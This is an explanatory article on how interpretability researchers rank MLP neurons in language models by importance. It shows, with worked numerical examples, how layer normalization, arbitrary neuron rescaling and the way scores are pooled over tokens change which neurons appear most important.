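# How normalization changes which neurons look important in a language model

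## What the scores measure, and a small example in which they disagree

A transformer language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The hidden units of the MLPs are the model's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

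Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, cannot inspect every neuron by hand, so they rank them. An importance score gives each neuron a number, either for one token (a word or piece of a word) or averaged over many, and the researchers then study, edit or delete the neurons at one end of the list. The common scores all start from the neuron's activation but differ in what they multiply or divide it by. Some take into account layer normalization, the model's own rescaling step, and others ignore it. As a result, two sensible scores can rank the same neurons quite differently even when both are calculated correctly.

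### From activation to contribution

In the plain form of the MLP, a neuron takes the dot product of its input x with a learned weight vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ. The outcome is one number, the activation a. A second weight matrix, the down-projection, holds one column for each neuron. That column is the neuron's output vector w, and the MLP's output is the sum of all the columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

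MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) and *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) both describe the layer this way. A neuron's contribution on a given token is therefore the vector a·w. After training, w is fixed and only the multiplier a varies with the text.

Many recent open models use a gated MLP instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, give the version in Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma. Each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and an up vector, and its activation is a product:

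a = σ(gate · x) × (up · x)

The down-projection then works as before. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) notes that Llama-3.1 uses the nonlinearity SiLU and Gemma-2 uses GELU. The resulting layers are called SwiGLU and GeGLU. Both functions return values near zero for strongly negative inputs and roughly the input for large positive ones. The gate factor therefore acts as a soft switch, and the up factor mostly determines the sign of the product.

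A neuron with an open gate and a negative up factor has a negative activation, so it adds −w. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative. Sorting neurons by signed activation puts this one near the bottom of the list on the tokens where it adds "John", which is a good reason to rank by absolute value.

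Chen and colleagues note that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the network. They use it for the MLP's hidden units, which are the values just before the down-projection. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses the same definition. The alternative is to use the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B and needed about a hundred times fewer hidden units than output coordinates to account for a grammatical behavior. They suspect that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, whereas nothing in the architecture singles out the output coordinates.

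All contributions end up in the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. The sum starts as the token's embedding. In each layer, the attention part adds its output, then the MLP adds its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into one number per vocabulary item, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Chu and colleagues stress that a vector a neuron adds at one layer stays available to every later layer. The vector does stay in the sum, but later layers receive the sum in altered form.

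### The rescaling step

What they receive is a normalized copy. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate of the stream by the root-mean-square size of all the coordinates:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(ε + mean of the squared coordinates)

Here g is a learned gain for each coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias. In both methods, the divisor depends on the whole stream, so doubling every coordinate leaves the output the same (ignoring ε), but enlarging a single coordinate shrinks all the others in the output.

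Written accounts of the transformer often skip this step. Chen and colleagues leave it out of their equation for the residual stream and say so, and the layer equations in *NEAT* omit it too. The omission does no harm when describing the architecture, but it can matter a great deal when scoring neurons. Researchers who keep the step must also choose whether to let the divisor respond to a neuron or hold it constant, which is the frozen-norm convention. Arora and colleagues use this convention to compute their scores. They run the model forward unchanged, but treat the divisor as a fixed number when they calculate derivatives in the backward pass.

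### Switching a neuron off

To find out whether a neuron matters, the obvious experiment is to remove it and look. Ablation replaces the activation with a reference value, runs the rest of the model again, and records how far some chosen output moves. That chosen output is the target, m. With zero as the reference value, the ablation effect is

m(a) − m(0)

so a positive number means that the neuron was holding m up, and a negative one that it was holding m down. Kavuri and colleagues, who work with GPT-2 large, set the neuron's column of the down-projection to zero instead of its activation. The two operations remove the same vector a·w.

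Researchers also use other reference values, such as the neuron's average activation or its value on a different prompt, and they differ over the target and where to intervene. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* intervenes only at the last token of the prompt and measures the difference between two logits. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* ablates at every position except the first. These choices affect the result, but ablation at least runs the actual model, including its normalization.

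Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each one, which for Llama-3.1-8B means about 459,000 passes for a single prompt. Researchers therefore want scores that can replace ablation and need only one or two passes for all the neurons together.

### Four families of score

In the table, ‖w‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the output vector, and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the target changes when the activation changes slightly.

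| Family | Formula | What enters besides the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | \|a\| | Nothing |
| Output-norm score | \|a\| · ‖w‖ | The length of the output vector |
| Output-norm ratio | \|a\| · ‖w‖ / ‖y‖ | Also the length of a larger vector y, such as the MLP's whole output or the residual stream |
| Gradient × activation | a · ∂m/∂a | The sensitivity of the target m to this neuron, on this input |

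The output-norm score is the length of the contribution a·w. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for looking beyond raw activation: a neuron can have a high activation and still barely change the MLP's output if its down-projection weights are small. The paper then divides the score by the length of the MLP's whole output. This ratio, called CETT, comes from earlier work.

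Papers define CETT differently. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses the same denominator. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) follows the procedure of Gao and colleagues but defines CETT as a·‖w‖, with no denominator and no absolute value. Omitting the denominator doesn't change the ranking of neurons within one layer on one token, because they all share it, but it can change rankings across layers or after averaging over tokens. Omitting the absolute value can change the ranking even within one layer on one token, because the "John" neuron would get a negative score.

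Gradient × activation, a · ∂m/∂a, is a first-order estimate of the ablation effect m(a) − m(0). It would be exact if m were linear in a, which it is not in a real network. By the chain rule, the product also equals the dot product of the contribution a·w with the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream at that layer. No other score in the table uses the direction of w or a target. Raw activation and the two output-norm scores give a neuron the same number whether the researcher is studying verb agreement or refusals. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical form of gradient × activation, taking the absolute value of the product with the log probability of the model's top next token as the target. The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass.

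### What people do with the rankings

Much of the research looks for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behavior. Arora and colleagues score every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, keep the top k, and replace every other neuron's activation with its average. Keeping around 200 neurons preserves almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Their score is related to gradient × activation, but with the divisor in RMSNorm and several other nonlinear steps frozen.

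Shilov and colleagues do something similar without naming the behavior in advance. They take the five top-scoring neurons in each layer on each of ten million prompts and look for groups that often appear together. One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Zeroing those six shifts the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, zero when they are identical). The median is only 0.053 when they instead keep the six, plus four neurons that rank in their layer's top five on more than 20% of all prompts, and zero every other MLP neuron in those layers. The search would have missed this group if the score had not ranked its neurons in the top five.

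Pruning uses the bottom of the ranking, because it aims to delete units the model can spare. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of many small MLPs. The language-modeling loss rose by 2.9%. A ranking by activation strength can therefore identify a large group of neurons that together hardly matter, but this doesn't show that it correctly orders the few at the top.

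Another pruning score, Wanda, multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the norm of the input that the weight acts on. In the down-projection, the norm of the Wanda scores in a neuron's column is ‖w‖ times the norm of the neuron's activation over the sample of text. This is the output-norm score pooled over tokens.

The most public use of rankings is to give neurons names. "Safety neuron" is a good case of what can go wrong, because the phrase has several definitions:

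- Chen and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training and rank neurons by the root-mean-square change in raw activation. *SafeSeek* (2026) restates their score as a mean absolute change, which is not quite the same quantity, and describes a rival definition based on how often a neuron fires on harmful as against harmless requests.
- Chu and colleagues project each neuron's average contribution onto a "refusal direction" in the residual stream and keep the neurons with large positive values.
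- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wanda score, and counts as safety neurons those that rank high on malicious prompts but not on benign ones.

These procedures may pick out different neurons. The change score in the first bullet does not include the output vector, while the projection used by Chu and colleagues depends on that vector's direction. A finding about "safety neurons" under one definition may therefore not hold under another. Other work selects neurons by raw activation alone. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) masks the ten neurons with the largest activations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, observes a drop on the task in question with little change on a general test, and concludes that the neurons hold task-specific knowledge. Masking ten random neurons did far less damage, so the ranking did better than random selection, but this comparison does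 not show whether another score would have found a better ten.

Gao and colleagues use a longer procedure to identify "hallucination neurons", or "H-Neurons". They compute the output-norm ratio for every neuron on the tokens of correct and incorrect answers, then fit a logistic regression to distinguish the two, with a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to zero. The H-Neurons are those left with positive weights, under 0.1% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier on these neurons reached 70.1% accuracy on trivia questions, against 56.1% for an equal number of random ones, but on questions about invented entities it did worse than the random set (43.1% against 50.6%). Normalizing the score differently could change which neurons the regression selects, because a penalty on the size of the coefficients favors inputs with a large numerical range unless they are standardized first.

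Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as "a measure of causal efficacy". That is too strong, because the ratio doesn't take the model's output into account. They did, however, run separate experiments in which scaling the chosen neurons up and down changed the model's behavior. A follow-up, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that the selected neurons predict hallucinations and that suppressing them shifts accuracy. It did not find that these neurons are the only ones that carry the signal. The regression seems to pick representatives from groups of correlated neurons.

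### Three neurons in four dimensions

The disagreement between scores does not depend on the complexity of a real model. Take a residual stream with four coordinates, apply RMSNorm with gain 1 (ignoring ε), and let the target m be the first coordinate after normalization. One can think of m as the logit of a token that the model reads off along the first axis. Before the neurons act, the stream is (2, 0, 0, 0). Three neurons then make up the whole of the MLP:

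| Neuron | Activation a | Output vector w | Contribution a·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | (0, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| B | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| C | 2 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 6, 0) |

The stream is now (3, 2, 6, 0). Its length is √(9 + 4 + 36) = 7, and with four coordinates the root-mean-square size is half the length, 3.5. So m = 3/3.5 ≈ 0.857.

The order by raw activation is A, C, B. The output norms of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 6, so the order by output norm is C, A, B. The MLP's whole output is (1, 2, 6, 0), which has length 6.40. Dividing the norms by this length gives 0.31, 0.16 and 0.94, which doesn't change the order.

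If we now consider the target, with the norm frozen at 3.5, a neuron can affect m only through the first coordinate. B adds 1 to that coordinate, so it scores 1/3.5 = 0.286. A and C add nothing to it and score zero, so B ranks first.

The scores change again when the divisor is allowed to vary with the stream. At the point (3, 2, 6, 0), the gradient of m with respect to the stream is (0.233, −0.035, −0.105, 0). The second and third entries are negative because increasing either coordinate enlarges the divisor without changing the numerator. The dot product of this gradient with each contribution is its gradient × activation score, which is −0.070 for A, 0.233 for B and −0.630 for C.

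To see which score came closest, switch the neurons off one at a time:

| Neuron switched off | Remaining stream | Divisor | m | Loss of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 6, 0) | 3.50 | 0.857 | |
| A | (3, 0, 6, 0) | 3.35 | 0.894 | −0.037 |
| B | (2, 2, 6, 0) | 3.32 | 0.603 | 0.254 |
| C | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 1.80 | 1.664 | −0.807 |

Neuron C matters most by a wide margin, although it adds nothing to the coordinate that m measures. Removing C cuts the divisor by almost half, which nearly doubles m. Neuron A has the largest activation but matters least.

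"Matters most" here means the largest change in either direction. Someone looking for neurons that support m would keep the signs and rank B first and C last, because C opposes m most strongly. Both rankings are legitimate, but for different questions, and published work uses both. Shilov and colleagues rank by absolute value, while Chu and colleagues keep only large positive scores.

Now suppose that a later component, such as an attention head, adds 24 to the fourth coordinate before the normalization, regardless of which neurons are on. The stream becomes (3, 2, 6, 24), its length rises from 7 to 25, the divisor rises from 3.5 to 12.5, and m drops to 0.24. The three neurons' activations and output vectors stay the same.

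| Score (A, B, C) | Stream of length 7 | Order by size | Stream of length 25 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 8, 1, 2 | A, C, B | 8, 1, 2 | A, C, B |
| Output norm | 2, 1, 6 | C, A, B | 2, 1, 6 | C, A, B |
| Output norm / length of MLP output | 0.31, 0.16, 0.94 | C, A, B | 0.31, 0.16, 0.94 | C, A, B |
| Output norm / length of stream | 0.29, 0.14, 0.86 | C, A, B | 0.08, 0.04, 0.24 | C, A, B |
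| Direct effect, frozen norm | 0, 0.286, 0 | B, then a tie | 0, 0.080, 0 | B, then a tie |
| Gradient × activation | −0.070, 0.233, −0.630 | C, B, A | −0.0015, 0.079, −0.014 | B, C, A |
| Loss of m under zero ablation | −0.037, 0.254, −0.807 | C, B, A | −0.0008, 0.079, −0.007 | B, C, A |

B is now the most important neuron, with an effect about eleven times that of C. Switching C off used to cut the divisor by 48%, but now that the stream has length 25, it cuts the divisor by 3%. C's activation and contribution haven't changed, so a score based only on those would stay the same. Dividing by the length of the stream gives lower ratios for all three neurons, but they fall by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

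The output norm therefore gives the correct top neuron only for the short stream, and the frozen-norm score gives it only for the long stream. Raw activation ranks A first in both streams, although ablation ranks it last in both.

Gradient × activation ranks the neurons correctly in both settings, which makes it look somewhat more accurate than it is. For the long stream, it gives A and C about twice their true effect, and the error can be much larger. If C's activation in the short stream is raised from 2 to 20, so that it adds 60 to the third coordinate, switching C off changes m by 1.56, but gradient × activation estimates a change of 0.10.

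## Raw activation and the arbitrary scale of a neuron

Neuron A in the opening example has the largest activation but matters least, because its output vector is short. Raw activation doesn't reflect the length of the output vector. Something similar could happen in any model, because the split between the size of a neuron's activation and the length of its output vector is partly arbitrary, and we can change it for any neuron without changing what the model does.

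Take a plain MLP with the nonlinearity ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z)

If we multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c, its activation a becomes c times larger on every token. If we also divide its output vector w by c, the neuron's contribution stays the same, because (c·a)(w/c) = a·w. Every later layer receives the same vectors, so the model computes the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states this rule for each hidden unit separately, so a layer with n neurons has n independent scales.

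A neuron's activation scale is also arbitrary in a gated MLP. The activation is σ(gate · x) × (up · x), which is linear in the up vector, so multiplying the up vector by c and dividing the output vector by c leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged for every input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves this for SwiGLU neurons. Rescaling the gate vector would change the function, because SiLU(c·z) does not equal c·SiLU(z), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out.

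The sign of a gated neuron's activation is as arbitrary as its size, because the up factor is linear and so c can be negative. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe adds −w with a negative activation. Flipping the signs of its up and output vectors makes it add "John" with a positive activation, without changing the model's behavior.

Applying c = 20 to neuron B raises its activation from 1 to 20 and shrinks its output vector from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.05, 0, 0, 0). Its contribution is still (1, 0, 0, 0), so the stream, the divisor and the target m don't change. But the order by raw activation changes from A, C, B to B, A, C. Other values of c would put B second or leave it last. With a separate c for each neuron, one can produce any order by raw activation among neurons that are not at exactly zero, without changing any predictions.

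Rescaling a neuron does not change the relative sizes of its activations on different tokens. If B's activation is three times as large on one token as on another, it stays three times as large whatever c is.

### Which scores survive

The output-norm score does not change because the two factors of c cancel: |c·a| · ‖w/c‖ = |a| · ‖w‖. The output-norm ratio does not change either, since its denominator is the length of the MLP's output or of the residual stream, and both vectors stay the same.

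A small change in the new activation changes the contribution by 1/c as much as the same change in the old one. The derivative of the target with respect to the activation is therefore 1/c times its old value, and multiplying it by the new activation c·a gives the original product, a · ∂m/∂a.

Rescaling a neuron also leaves its ablation effect unchanged if ablation sets the neuron to zero or to its own mean, because the mean changes by the same factor as the activation. The effect would change if ablation set every neuron to a fixed nonzero value such as 1.

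| Score | After rescaling by c | Same ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, \|a\| | Multiplied by \|c\| | No |
| Length of output vector, ‖w‖ | Divided by \|c\| | No |
| Gradient alone, \|∂m/∂a\| | Divided by \|c\| | No |
| Output-norm score, \|a\| · ‖w‖ | Unchanged | Yes |
| Output-norm ratio | Unchanged | Yes |
| Gradient × activation | Unchanged | Yes |
| Standardized activation, absolute value | Unchanged | Yes |
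| Effect of zero or mean ablation | Unchanged | Yes |

The signed version of CETT, a · ‖w‖, survives a positive c but changes sign with a negative one.

Gradients with respect to the weights have the same defect as the gradient with respect to the activation. Rescaling divides the gradient for the up vector by c and multiplies the gradient for the output vector by c. Kim proves that if none of these gradients is zero, some choice of scales will produce any desired ranking of the neurons by the gradients' combined size. Kim also rescaled the neurons in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and gated MLPs, and compared the top of the ranking before and after. The median overlap was 0.352, although the model's predicted tokens stayed the same. Multiplying the norm of each weight gradient by the norm of the corresponding weights removes the problem because the factors of c cancel, as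 they do when the activation gradient is multiplied by the activation.

### The ungated GELU

GPT-2 and BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, use GELU without a gate. GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and it follows ReLU's scaling rule only approximately. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.84 to 1.95, where exact scaling would give 1.68. Doubling it from 3 to 6 raises the output from 2.996 to 6.000, very close to the 5.992 that exact scaling would give. For negative inputs, doubling from −1 to −2 moves the output closer to zero, from −0.16 to −0.05, where exact scaling would double it.

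The symmetry therefore nearly holds for a neuron whose inputs are mostly far from zero, but fails when they are mostly near zero. In these models, the size of the input weights has some functional meaning because it determines how sharply the neuron switches on. But raw activation is still an incomplete measure of importance, because it leaves out the length of the output vector.

### Scale in trained models

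Nobody sets a neuron's scale by hand, and training might push neurons towards comparable scales. The obvious candidate is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. In its simplest form, it amounts to adding a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖w‖²)

Here u is the up vector (in a ReLU MLP, the input weights and bias) and λ sets the strength. Rescaling by c leaves the rest of the loss alone but turns the penalty into (λ/2)(c²‖u‖² + ‖w‖²/c²). Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

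c = √(‖w‖ / ‖u‖)

and with this c both vectors have length √(‖u‖·‖w‖). Unless the two lengths are already equal, some rescaling lowers the penalty at no cost in accuracy, so at a minimum of the total loss every neuron is balanced.

The penalty brings ‖u‖ and ‖w‖ into balance gradually during training. If L is the loss without the penalty, then u · ∂L/∂u and w · ∂L/∂w are equal, because both are the sum over tokens of a · ∂L/∂a. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gradient of L therefore changes ‖u‖² and ‖w‖² at the same rate, which leaves their difference unchanged. The penalty shrinks that difference in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time.

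Even when balance gives u and w the same length s, raw activation isn't equivalent to the output norm, because the activation is proportional to s and the output norm is proportional to s². Suppose one neuron has s = 1 and would have activation 10 at unit scale, while another has s = 2 and would have activation 4 at unit scale. Their activations are 10 and 8, but their output norms are 10 and 16, so the order reverses. Balance does rule out a neuron with a very long up vector and a very short output vector, which could have an enormous activation despite being unimportant.

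The claim that real language models end up near this balance is an inference. They are usually trained with Adam-family optimizers, which adjust each weight's step by its past gradients, so the two squared lengths need not change at the same rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) also found that, in its LLaMA training runs, the learned gains in the normalization layers could grow to counteract the shrinking of the weights, most clearly in attention. A gain in front of an MLP acts on all of its neurons, so this growth should matter more for comparisons across layers than within one.

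There is also evidence that a neuron's scale affects how it learns. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, in two-layer networks without biases, making a neuron's outgoing weights ρ times larger and its incoming weights ρ times smaller lets the direction of the incoming weights change ρ² times as fast. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) trained small SwiGLU models after rescaling their up and output weights. In a 48-layer model, ordinary training ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 34.78 points higher than the paper's own symmetry-aware method. This was a single run, but if it is typical, a trained neuron's scale partly reflects the path of its training rather than its importance on the current token.

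Measuring the spread of output-vector lengths would directly settle how much scale matters. This takes only the weights, but the closest published figures seem to be for attention. Kim calculated the factor c that would balance paired attention projections in eight public text and image models, and found values between 0.837 and 1.077. Since c is the square root of a ratio of norms, the norms differ by up to about 30%. If MLP neurons were similar, the arbitrary part of their scale would rarely reorder neurons with very different activations, though it could easily reorder those with similar activations. Shilov and colleagues found almost no gain in Llama-3.1-8B from weighting activations by output norm, which is weak evidence that lengths within a layer do not vary greatly.

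Some rescaling is done deliberately after training. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, and Kim notes that several methods first shift scale between paired weight matrices to even out their ranges. If they do this to the MLP's up and down projections, the compressed model has nearly the same outputs as the original but different activations. A list of top neurons by raw activation may therefore differ between the two.

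### Standardizing a neuron against itself

One remedy is to measure each activation against the neuron's own history:

z = (a − μ) / σ

In this formula μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation over a sample of text (σ is not the nonlinearity here). Rescaling multiplies a and μ by c and σ by |c|, so the size of z stays the same.

The standardized score measures how unusual an activation is, which is not quite importance. Take a neuron that has activation h on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is p·h and its standard deviation is h·√(p(1 − p)), so whenever it fires,

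z = √((1 − p) / p)

The height h cancels out. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens scores 9.95 each time it fires, whether its contribution is the largest in the layer or too small to notice. A neuron that adds a large, nearly constant vector on every token typically scores only about 1 in absolute value, even if the model would break without it, because its small deviations are divided by a similarly small σ. Standardizing removes real differences in scale between neurons along with the arbitrary ones.

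Multiplying z by the length of the output vector, ‖w‖, doesn't put the real part back, because rescaling changes ‖w‖ but not z, so the product depends on c again. The same is true of z times the gradient, which Shilov and colleagues tried. They built groups of neurons from the top five per layer under each score, then counted the prompts for which some group passed their ablation tests. Standardizing the activation slightly reduced the share of prompts covered, from 9.94% to 9.04% for gradient × activation and from 2.72% to 2.53% for activation alone.

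Researchers also use two simpler measures to compare a single neuron's activations with each other: the activation's percentile, and its fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. Neither changes when the activations are multiplied by a positive c. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata discusses which to use when deciding how far down to read a neuron's weaker activations. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about, but is "somewhat against trying to standardize things across all neurons", preferring to trust the range that each neuron learned. That is reasonable for describing a single neuron, since its range is fixed up to one factor, but it helps less when comparing two neurons.

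### Averages, peaks and what lies between

Most rankings cover many tokens, so researchers also have to pool the activations. The usual choices are the mean absolute value, the root-mean-square and the maximum. Consider three neurons over 100 tokens:

| Neuron | Activation | Mean | Root-mean-square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 on every token | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1 |
| Occasional | 4 on 20 tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | **1.79** | 4 |
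| Rare | 12 on one token, otherwise 0 | 0.12 | 1.20 | **12** |

Each way of pooling activations across tokens ranks a different neuron first. If a neuron has activation h on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is p·h, its root-mean-square is √p·h and its maximum is h. Firing rarely therefore lowers the mean most, the root-mean-square less and the maximum not at all. The maximum also depends on a single token and tends to rise as the sample grows.

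Taking the mean without the absolute value is riskier in gated models, because a neuron that is strongly positive on half the tokens and strongly negative on the other half averages out to zero. With any of these choices, the pooled value still grows by a factor of |c| under rescaling, which multiplying by ‖w‖ corrects.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

An early experiment shows how ranking neurons by raw activation can go wrong. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They gave the model several differently worded prompts for each fact, with the answer blanked out. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred across most of the prompts. Their own score summed gradients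 as a neuron's activation was raised from zero to its actual value. As a baseline, they followed the same procedure with raw activation as the score.

The two scores yielded about the same number of neurons per fact, 4.13 with gradients and 3.96 with raw activation. This is by design, because the researchers tuned the recurrence threshold until the average lay between two and five. The difference is in which neurons they were:

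| | Gradient-based score | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability of the right answer, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability of the right answer, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

About half of the neurons that raw activation selected for one fact were also selected for a fact of an unrelated kind. Dai and colleagues then measured average activations on web text. The neurons selected by raw activation averaged 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random ones, so they were active largely regardless of the text. The gradient-selected neurons averaged 0.49 on prompts that expressed the fact and −0.02 on random ones.

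These look like the steady neurons of the previous table. Standardizing might have pushed them down the list, since it subtracts a neuron's usual activation, but that also depends on how much each neuron varies. The experiment does not show how much steadiness, arbitrary scale and leaving out the target each contributed to the failure. The comparison also favors gradients to some extent, because the gradient score and the ablation test both use the probability of the right answer. Even so, a fall of 1.47% is a poor result for a ranking's top neurons.

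### Deleting the weakest activations

Raw activation does better at identifying the neurons that matter least. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest activations in a Qwen model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. How much this shows depends on how "weakest" is defined. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the rule keeps the 320 most strongly activated neurons in each layer for each token, out of the 4,096 (7.8%) in the experts (small MLPs) selected for that token. The rule therefore compares raw activations only within one layer and token, and the description includes no weighting by output norm.

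The rule therefore depends on the arbitrary scales. Giving the least useful neurons a large c would make the rule keep mostly those and badly damage the model, even though rescaling alone does not change the model's output. The small rise in loss suggests that training left this model's neurons on fairly comparable scales. The 7.8% is an upper limit on the share of these neurons needed at that loss, because ranking them by a better score might achieve the same loss with fewer.

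The percentage leaves out one expert that processes every token, which the researchers left unchanged. inneratom-ai puts the share kept at about 18% when that expert's neurons are counted, or 12% when all active neurons are ranked together. In 17 models without separate experts, the share needed to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9% was often higher. It fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

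Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons in the Qwen model have most of their downstream influence when their activation is above their own 97th percentile or below their own 3rd. A percentile ranks an activation only against the same neuron's other activations, so this finding would hold under any rescaling, though a negative c would swap the two ends. It helps a researcher decide which tokens to examine for a given neuron, but not which neuron to examine first.

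## Output norms and shares of the output

The simplest score that doesn't depend on a neuron's arbitrary scale is the length of its contribution. A neuron adds a·w₁ to the first coordinate of the residual stream, a·w₂ to the second, and so on, so the length of what it adds is

‖a·w‖ = √(a²w₁² + a²w₂² + …) = |a| · ‖w‖

This output-norm score takes barely more compute than raw activation. The lengths ‖w‖ depend only on the weights, so a researcher computes them once per model and gets the activations from a single forward pass.

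*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to look for safety neurons in models that take images as well as text. The method needs both factors because the length of the output vector alone doesn't show whether a given input activated the neuron.

### What to divide by

A length of 5 means little on its own, so researchers often divide it by some larger length. Gao and colleagues use the length of the MLP's whole output, which gives the ratio they call CETT. In *Sharing Matters*, a study of multilingual models, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) divide by the sum of the output norms of all the neurons in the layer and call the result the contribution score. One could also divide by the length of the residual stream, the vector that later layers receive.

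None of these denominators changes the order of neurons within one layer on one token, because every neuron's score is divided by the same number. Shi and colleagues, for example, divide each neuron's score by the sum for its layer and then keep the top 3% of neurons in each layer, so they would get the same list without the division.

Averaging over tokens is different because the denominator changes from token to token. In a hypothetical example, P and Q are neurons in the same layer. On the first token, the MLP's output has length 30, P adds a vector of length 3, and Q adds one of length 5. On the second token, the output has length 2, P adds a vector of length 1, and Q adds one of length 0.2. The other denominators are the sum of the output norms of all the neurons in the layer, which is 60 on the first token and 40 on the second, and the length of the residual stream, which is 100 on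 both.

| Score | P on each token | P's average | Q on each token | Q's average | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output norm | 3, 1 | 2.0 | 5, 0.2 | 2.6 | Q |
| Divided by the MLP's output (30, 2) | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.13 | P |
| Divided by the sum of norms (60, 40) | 0.050, 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.083, 0.005 | 0.044 | Q |
| Divided by the residual stream (100, 100) | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050, 0.002 | 0.026 | Q |

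Averaging the ratios amounts to taking a weighted average of the lengths, with weight 1/‖y‖ on each token, where y is the MLP's output. The second token, where P has the larger length, therefore counts 15 times as much as the first. The choice of denominator can reverse the order of two neurons only if each has the larger length on a different token.

The extra weight on the second token may not be justified. The MLP adds little to the stream there, and P's vector is only 1% as long as the stream, so P's large share of the MLP's output may not matter much to the rest of the model. A researcher who wants to know which neurons contribute most to their own layer's output might still prefer the ratio.

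The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Dividing each neuron's total length by the total length of the outputs gives 4/32 = 0.125 for P and 5.2/32 = 0.163 for Q. This method always ranks neurons in the same order as their plain averages. Shi and colleagues average even earlier, taking the mean of the signed activation over a dataset before computing the length, so positive and negative activations cancel.

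A ranking across several layers can also reverse on a single token, because output length differs between layers. A contribution of length 1 in a layer with an output of length 2 has a higher ratio (0.5) than a contribution of length 3 in a layer with an output of length 30 (0.1).

### Why the ratios are not shares

Gao and colleagues describe their ratio as capturing "the fraction of the information flow" attributable to a neuron. Fractions of a whole should sum to one, but the ratios in a layer usually sum to more. They can't sum to less, because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, and they sum to exactly one only when all the contributions point the same way.

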